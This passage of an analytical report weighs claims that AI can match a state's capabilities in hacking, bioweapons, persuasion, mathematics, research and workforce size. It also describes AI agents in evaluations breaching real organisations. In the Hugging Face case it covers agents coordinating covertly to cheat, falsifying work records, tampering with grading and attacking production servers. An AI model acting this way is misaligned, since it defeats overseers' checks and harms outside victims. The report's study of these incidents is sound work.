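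The attackers were also "prominent" criminals working together, so this is another case of AI helping people who were already skilled. The exploit may never have had a victim. The case is a milestone in criminals' access to zero-days, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can run an operation.

Google's September report, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), comes closer to that question. An attacker who had already broken into one organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The AI dealt with technical problems and changed the addresses it attacked from without an operator's help. It is less clear who the attacker was. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group, while SiliconANGLE describes an unnamed attacker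 and discusses TeamPCP separately.

Google said in that report that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Two days later, Anthropic described attacks that had run for hours or days with minimal human supervision. The two companies may have meant different things by autonomy, since people still picked the targets in Anthropic's cases. A Chinese-linked group used Google's Gemini to design an automated hacking system and tried to build it, but did not succeed.

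By mid-November, Google's next report had described a framework called exploit_agent that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google linked it to activity against French websites, particularly in media, entertainment and education. Attackers were also using AI to compare software before and after a security update, work out what the update had fixed, and attack anyone who had not installed it.

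This gives defenders less time to install updates. But attacking whoever is late with an update is easier than getting into one particular ministry, as a spy might have to. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, said that attackers were still exploiting known, unfixed problems with "much greater speed and scale", and mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods.

### What "state-level" means in these cases

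In these reports, "state-level" mostly means the labour of a large team. Anthropic says reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and data processing used to set well-resourced operations apart, and AI now does much of all four. The criminals and the activist showed no sign of having the legal cover and long-established access that RAND associates with states. GTG-20006 came closest to a traditional state operation. It used a chain of iPhone exploits and broke into companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi, partly to reach Ukrainian officials when they travelled.

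News coverage has often blurred this distinction, as in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and Riley's similar headline. Anthropic encouraged that reading by writing in its report that AI gives other attackers "the same capabilities previously only accessible to state actors", and that intent is now the main difference between the two groups. The cases don't support a claim that broad. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered the same report under a plainer and more accurate headline.

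SecurityWeek's headline attributed the warning to Google, but the comparison with nation states was in the journalist's words. SiliconANGLE called the May zero-day the "first confirmed case" of criminals using AI to build a working one, although Google had written only that it believed AI was involved. Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 as "AI-orchestrated" is fair for the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved each major stage.

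Google's marketing also made stronger claims than its analyst did. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the November findings with the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and advertised Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. The post did not mention that most attackers were still targeting known flaws.

### The interests of the companies

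Google and Anthropic both sell AI and encourage customers to use it for defence. Google's May report includes a link to request a product demonstration, and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 advises security teams to try using AI to detect threats and respond to incidents. Frightening accounts of AI attacks can help sell these products. An account of Claude doing the work of a whole criminal team also advertises the model.

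The same companies also have reasons to play down misuse, since it can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable is good publicity for those models' safeguards, and outsiders can't check it. Google had less reason to play down the zero-day, because it did not believe Gemini was the model involved.

The reports may still be accurate, and no outsider has the logs needed to replace them. The most credible parts are usually the details that hurt the company's marketing, such as Claude inventing credentials. Confirmation by another company also helps, though it is rare. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic later linked to GTG-20006. Microsoft also sells security products, but it had its own evidence, so the two companies are less likely to have made the same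 mistake.

### Breaches during misconfigured tests

Some of the clearest evidence that models can break into real systems came from accidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured hacking evaluations. The incidents dated back to April. Mythos 5 had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July.

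The evidence that AI models carried out these breaches is unusually strong, because the developers could examine records of their own tests and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing breach. No criminal was directing the models towards these victims. The incidents therefore show that models' hacking skills can carry over from exercises to real systems, and that developers can't assume their test environments will contain a model.

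These breaches are much weaker evidence of state-level capability. Nobody chose the victims for the strength of their defences, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many real systems the models tried to enter. The models were also working on hacking tasks in evaluations, so the breaches don't show that a model would start attacking people during ordinary work. Nor does an accidental break-in show that a model could reach a chosen target and keep its access secret for months.

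## What AI can do in weapons, persuasion and research

A claim that AI can match a whole state covers most of the fields states work in, and hacking suits AI better than most of them. The work takes place entirely on computers. An agent often learns within seconds whether an exploit has worked, and on an undefended network a failed attempt sets it back very little. Developers can also train models for hacking fairly cheaply, because software can generate the exercises and check the answers.

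Most other state functions lack some of these advantages. A laboratory experiment may take days and fail for reasons that nobody notices at the time. Propaganda depends on an audience that can stop listening, and a treaty needs a foreign government's signature. So even a model that can take over AISI's hardest simulated network needs separate tests in these fields.

### Biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained staff but failed to make an effective biological weapon. The worry is that AI could supply the missing know-how, perhaps even to beginners.

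*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that uplift claim in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together model the making of a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

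Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, though some benefit is more likely than none. For the three core tasks alone, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the top of that range to the success rate of the group without AI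 gives:

6.6% × 2.35 ≈ 15.5%

Even then, about five in six novices would have failed.

The AI group did make more progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a good reason to distrust impressions of uplift from anyone who hasn't tried the work.

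In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its higher threshold for novel ones. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The trial doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic was considering newer models and more capable users. Mythos 5 came out about a year after the models in the trial. A well-resourced group would have trained staff and a working laboratory, so it might gain a lot from advice on planning and troubleshooting. Leading models already outperform experts in written tests of these skills. A beginner with the same advice could still ruin the experiment through poor lab technique. A developer can also reasonably add safeguards against a risk that nobody has measured yet.

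Neither finding can be extended to a state's weapons programme. Such a programme has to produce, store and deliver a weapon while keeping its staff alive and its work secret, and the trial covered far less than that. Inventing new weapons is closer to what the most advanced state programmes have attempted, and Anthropic thinks its models have not reached that threshold. A trial that gave 2026 models to experienced laboratory workers would be more informative about state-level capability than another trial with novices.

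### Persuasion

Researchers have compared AI directly with some of the best human persuaders they could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

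In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat did. They also shifted opinion more than any of the groups of people did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
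| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | More research, and about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 4.1 |

The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the AI did better. Its main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

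Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also largely unable to tell which claims were false, which could make it easier for a government willing to lie to persuade people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So AI could change what people did as well as what they told researchers, at least with small sums.

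Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

For a state's influence campaign, the hardest part may be getting the conversation at all. Suppose a government wanted to hold one 14-minute conversation with each of 10 million foreign voters. The total would be:

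10,000,000 × 14 ÷ 60 ≈ 2.3 million hours

The conversations would take 2.3 million hours, or about 1,170 years of full-time work for human persuaders. AI could do most of this work, but voters would still have to give up those hours, and the participants in these experiments were paid. The campaign would also need accounts that social media companies didn't remove. If the lasting effect was only 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, one conversation per voter might not change many votes. Repeated conversations might work better, but the experiments didn't test them.

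Parties and officials in the target country could also use the same models to argue against a foreign government's campaign, and people may trust a friend or a familiar politician more than a stranger. State propaganda agencies often work through broadcasters and local allies for this reason. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can match or beat expert persuaders in text conversations with willing strangers. For a whole campaign, they mainly support an uplift claim, since a small group could now write as many messages as a large staff.

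### Mathematics

The whole-state argument also relies heavily on research, and mathematics offers some of the clearest tests of research skill. A computer can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

Many of the tests use open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

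Bloom has since helped design a fairer test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and a solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI systems each got one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68.

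The score is low, but the test was extremely hard. Most professional mathematicians would probably have solved none of the problems in three days, so the score doesn't mean that Astra is worse at mathematics than they are. The result does show that nobody could rely on Astra to solve a particular problem of this difficulty for $300.

Scores under a fixed budget can also become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI published on 6 October. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate comparable to Astra's 3%.

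International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them, though it may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too.

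Much of the work still needs checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. News reports conflict on whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has endorsed the results.

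A computer can confirm that a Lean proof establishes the statement in the code, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the original problem. The written paper can also differ from the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem despite the mismatch.

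In late October OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, so outsiders can't yet count the result as evidence.

It is also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. It published some of the model's reasoning but not the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes accused the company of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

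One of them, Levent Alpöge, now works for Anthropic. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, he announced in November that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The summary says researchers have since verified the proof, but not who they were or how they did it. If the proof holds up, it would be a historic result for a mathematician working with AI, but weaker evidence that Claude could have done the same alone.

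Together, these results are strong evidence that AI can now do some original mathematics at a very high level, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

### Open-ended research

In mathematics, the problem has usually been stated already and there is a definite way to check the answer, but scientists often have to decide which experiment is worth doing and whether the result means anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on this kind of work using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question, six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents produced.

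The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. The agents' initial ideas also resembled the authors' own.

Their judgement was much worse. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early and presented the failures as findings. Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the complaints that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, whereas a human researcher who got the same review a dozen times would probably have started again.

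Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the model and software probably don't explain the result. But the study came out before GPT-6 Astra, and its findings may become outdated as quickly as the findings about hacking have.

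For now, this is a serious problem for the whole-state claim. Much military research is closer to these open-ended questions than to an Erdős problem. No program can check in seconds whether a new radar will work in bad weather or whether an intelligence service has misread a rival's plans. If agents can't recognise a dead end, running extra copies may mostly mean exploring more dead ends.

### Force, policing, taxation and diplomacy

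AI's ability to perform a state's most basic functions is harder to test because those functions depend on equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. AI has had some narrow successes in this area. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent knew its opponent's exact position throughout, which a pilot in real combat would not. DARPA later flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed one but did not announce who won. Even a perfect AI pilot would need aircraft, fuel, missiles and a commander who chose sensible targets.

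Police forces use face-recognition software to help pick out suspects, and tax authorities use algorithms to help decide whose returns to examine. Officials still make the arrests and collect the money. Mistakes can do serious harm. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring algorithm contributed to a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

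The closest comparison for diplomacy is the board game Diplomacy. Meta's Cicero played it in an online league in 2022, negotiating with people in writing, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This took persuasion and planning, but unlike in real diplomacy, the rules fixed the players' goals and a broken promise had no consequences after the game ended.

None of these examples shows that AI could command an army, keep order in a city, run a tax system or negotiate a peace treaty. For a more direct test, an AI and a human staff could plan the same military exercise, or a tax authority could have an AI and its own officials choose separate samples of returns, then compare how much unpaid tax each found. Those tests would still measure only skill at planning and inspection.

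| Function | Best evidence described here | Nearest human comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Novices with internet access | Newer models, trained teams, and production and delivery |
| Persuasion | Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | Reaching unpaid audiences and changing their minds for long |
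| Mathematics | Fixed-budget Erdős test and OpenAI's manuscripts | Research mathematicians | Independent checking and a known success rate |
| Open-ended research | Two AI-written papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | More questions, other sciences and newer models |
| Military force | Simulated dogfights | One fighter pilot | Command, supply and real combat |
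| Policing | Face recognition | Officers looking for suspects | Arrests, use of force and public consent |
| Taxation | Algorithms that select cases to examine | Tax inspectors | Fair decisions and the authority to collect |
| Diplomacy | Cicero's results in a board game | Online players | Real interests and lasting consequences |

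## How many AI workers there could be and how well they work together

The whole-state claim relies on numbers as well as skill, but nobody publishes a count of AI workers. Some companies do say how many tokens their systems process, which allows a rough estimate:

workers = tokens the fleet produces per second ÷ tokens per second that one worker needs

A worker here means enough AI output to replace one skilled person during working hours, on tasks the AI can do.

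### A first estimate

In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so that comes to:

1.3 quadrillion ÷ 2.63 million ≈ 500 million tokens a second

If one worker needs 50 tokens a second, Google was running the equivalent of 10 million workers. By May 2026 it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or the equivalent of 24 million workers. Google alone would have almost half as many workers as Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses.

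The raw total is far too high, mainly because most of those tokens are probably input. A model that reads a long document and writes a short summary processes many tokens but produces few. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. At that ratio, Google would be producing about 130 million tokens a second.

If the fleet works on tasks at its 50% time horizon, half of its attempts fail by definition. Someone also has to identify the failures, and if other copies do this, they use tokens that could have gone to new work. A reasonable guess is that checking uses a quarter of the fleet's output, though the true share will depend on the task.

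Google was also already using this capacity to serve its customers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said demand was "meaningfully exceeding available supply". In October 2026 Google's model APIs, the services that let customers build its models into their own software, were processing 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. Google could cut these customers off, but at a heavy cost, so the table assumes it could divert a tenth of its capacity to a new project.

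| Step | Calculation | Workers at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, May 2026 | 1.2 billion ÷ 50 | 24 million |
| Output only | ÷ 9 | 2.7 million |
| Half of attempts fail | × 0.5 | 1.3 million |
| A quarter of output goes on checking | × 0.75 | 1 million |
| A tenth is free for new work | × 0.1 | 100,000 |

The corrections reduce the count by a factor of 240. But AI systems can work around the clock, so 100,000 AI workers running at any moment would replace about 300,000 people who each work eight hours a day.

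Token totals are also an imperfect measure of work. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. A company's token count can rise sharply while its systems do little extra work. Google's total also includes small, cheap models, such as those that write search summaries. The same chips would produce fewer tokens if they ran a model good enough to replace an expert.

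### Starting from the chips

Another method is to estimate how much the chips could produce if their owners used them only to run AI models. Epoch AI did this for the Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and considered requests of three lengths.

With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second, enough for 400 million workers at 50 tokens a second each. With 25,000 tokens of input, roughly the average for AI programming agents, they could produce 6 billion, enough for 120 million workers. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million, enough for 10 million workers.

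Long requests take more chip time per token than short ones. To write each new token, a language model has to fetch a stored record of everything it has read so far. The longer the record, the more time the chips spend moving data and the fewer copies of the model they can run at once. Programming sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens, so an agent that needs to remember the details of a long project will often be among those that take the most chip time per token.

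Epoch AI's figures are for output, so they need no correction for input tokens, but they do need the other corrections. They also combine the chips of every company and government. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject. That share may grow substantially within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

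### Other estimates

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's tokens, May 2026 | One company's output, corrected for failure and checking | 1 million workers, perhaps 100,000 of them free for new work |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI, late 2025 | Human-equivalent workers on tasks AI can do | 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Frontier-model agents that could run at once on memory chips shipped through 2027, worldwide | 33–171 million |
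| AI 2027 | Copies doing research at the leading company by the end of 2027 | 1 million, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person |
| Amodei | An illustration | 50 million, each acting ten times as fast as a person |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* comes closest to the method used here. It estimates that OpenAI's chips could produce about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day, then divides that by the number of tokens one worker needs. Epoch AI calls the result speculative, and the top of its range is 750 times the bottom.

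AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, predicts an AI workforce that happens to match Amodei's number if faster work is counted as extra workers. Running the copies would take only 6% of the company's computing power, but the forecast assumes specialised chips and large efficiency gains by then.

Epoch AI's October estimate is the best available check on Amodei's figure because it is recent and covers the date he had in mind. His figure of 50 million agents falls within the estimate's range, so it is reasonable for all the world's chips combined. If the three American laboratories still had their 2025 share of the chips, they could run about 7 million to 51 million agents together. A single company could reach 50 million only with a much larger share or a more efficient model. Epoch AI thinks the same memory could run billions of copies of efficient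 open models, though these models would probably be less capable than the best ones.

Amodei's geniuses also work ten times as fast as other people, which raises the requirement considerably. At 50 tokens a second for each ordinary worker, they would need:

50 million × 50 × 10 = 25 billion output tokens a second

That is more than all the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could have produced, even with short requests. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, or nearly twelvefold in two years. At that rate, the world's chips could produce about 70 billion tokens a second by the end of 2027 with medium-length requests, but only about 6 billion with the longest. The country of geniuses would need more than a third of the supply with medium-length requests and more than the whole supply with the longest.

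This projection may be too low because it holds the model fixed. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its newest publications, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. But developers tend to use such gains for larger models and longer reasoning, so the number of top-level workers may grow more slowly than the number of workers at today's level.

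### The assumption that matters most

Nobody knows how many tokens an AI would need to do one person's work. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 tokens a second. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy 80 million AI workers. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on these, or 28 to 278 tokens for each second of the person's time, which would reduce the number of workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million.

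The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the estimate of 100,000 free workers at Google. The ranges for tokens and input come from Epoch AI's figures, and the others are guesses.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Workers | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one worker | 50 | 278 to 8.3 | 18,000 to 600,000 | 33 |
| Input tokens for each output token | 8 | 128 to 8 | 7,000 to 100,000 | 14 |
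| Share of capacity free for new work | 10% | 5% to 50% | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10 |
| Attempts that fail | 50% | 80% to 10% | 40,000 to 180,000 | 4.5 |
| Output spent on checking | 25% | 50% to 10% | 67,000 to 120,000 | 1.8 |

The estimated number of AI workers depends most on the assumed number of tokens per worker. In estimates that start from chips, the assumed length of requests matters about as much, since it changed Epoch AI's figure for world output fortyfold. An estimate that doesn't state these two assumptions leaves out most of the calculation.

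Each copy's speed depends on the same conversion. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable, and several leading models ran at about that speed in 2026. At 35 tokens a second, a copy works about four times as fast as a person thinks. But on software tasks that need 278 tokens for each second of human work, it would take eight times as long as a person. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed therefore requires either much faster chips or models that need far fewer tokens to reach an answer.

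Counting AI workers is also meaningless for tasks the model can't do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI may be able to run enough copies of a model to do the programming and translation of millions of workers, but if no copy can run a research project well, OpenAI still has no AI research directors.

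### Copies are not independent experts

Suppose a government asks an AI system how many years a rival will need to build a new missile, and one copy's answer is typically off by four years. Averaging the answers of several copies reduces this error only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. Because they share the same training and weights, if one overlooks the rival's shortage of test sites, the others may well overlook it too.

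Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the errors of any two copies are unrelated, and 1 if all the copies are always wrong in the same way. If a single answer has variance σ² (the square of its typical error), the average of n answers has variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent experts, each as good as one copy, has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that n copies are worth:

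m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a million copies and r = 0.1:

m = 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 100 copies are worth | 1 million copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

However many copies the government asks, averaging their answers is no more accurate than averaging 1 ÷ r independent answers. With r = 0.1, asking more copies can reduce the typical error in the missile estimate from four years to about 15 months, but no further. If the million copies had been independent, the error would have fallen to a day and a half.

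The value of 0.1 is only an example, and copies of one model given the same documents might have a much higher correlation. An agency could lower the correlation by using models from several developers or by giving each copy different evidence. But when Kirgis and colleagues ran their research test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they saw nearly all the same failures, so adding a second company's model won't necessarily lower the correlation much.

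None of this applies to work that can be divided up, because the formula describes copies that all answer the same question. If a million copies each translate a different intercepted letter, the agency gets a million translated letters, however similar the copies are. The same is true of searching different pieces of software for flaws. Every copy might still mistranslate the same slang, but the rest of the work would still be useful despite that shared weakness.

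An intelligence agency could easily divide the sorting of a million stolen emails among many workers, but deciding whether the emails show that a rival is preparing for war requires a single judgement. Many projects also have steps that must happen in order, and somebody has to fit the finished pieces together. In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they could divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

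### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. AI agents directed by one engineer ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a new setting, such as another programming language, without changing what it does.

The agents ported about 48,700 lines a day. Assuming a programmer could port 500 lines a day, the same job would take almost 100 programmers 11 days. RAND allows about that many people for an OC4 operation, but for a year.

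Ports suit this kind of workforce unusually well. The old program already shows what each part of the new one should do, so the engineer can give different files to different agents without first deciding what to build. Tests written for the old program can often check the new one, so an agent may discover a mistake within minutes, and the mistake needn't delay agents working on other files.

A port is therefore good evidence that one person can direct a very large amount of well-defined work. It is much weaker evidence that one person could direct work on a new weapon or a foreign policy, because there is no finished version to copy.

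Checking also limits how much one person can direct. At 500 lines an hour, reading all of Bun would take about 1,070 hours, but 11 days contain only 264. To finish in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour without sleeping, so automated tests and other agents almost certainly did most of the checking.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a better test of whether AI agents can organise themselves, because nobody planned the cooperation behind it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300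 records of individual agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible because the flaw that the agent has to use doesn't allow a break-in. Many of the agents on the message board had been given one of these exercises, so they would all have benefited from a way to cheat that worked on any exercise.

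Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. About ten hours after the board started, a newly arrived agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and became the main coordinator. It split the work into three approaches: swapping the target software for an easier version, falsifying the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents who received them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or indirectly.

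The agents also took on specialised roles. Some became recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP helped prevent agents from damaging shared equipment, but they didn't always work, and conflicts sometimes broke out.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of how ExploitGym graded its exercises. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that uploading a specially made dataset made the company's server release unrelated data. After a second agent repeated the trick and posted instructions, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in. That afternoon a third agent ran its own code on the company's servers and soon became one of the attack's coordinators.

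About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

AI agents can divide up a large job, share discoveries and change direction together without a person in charge. Wijk and colleagues think a group of agents reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some of the experiments required an agent to sacrifice its own run, so a lone agent could not have carried them out and then used the results.

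The number of agents still overstates how much work they did. If all 700 had worked on the attack for 24 hours, as productively as a skilled person, they would have done about eight person-years of work. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years. The main discoveries also came from a handful of agents, and the others mostly followed them.

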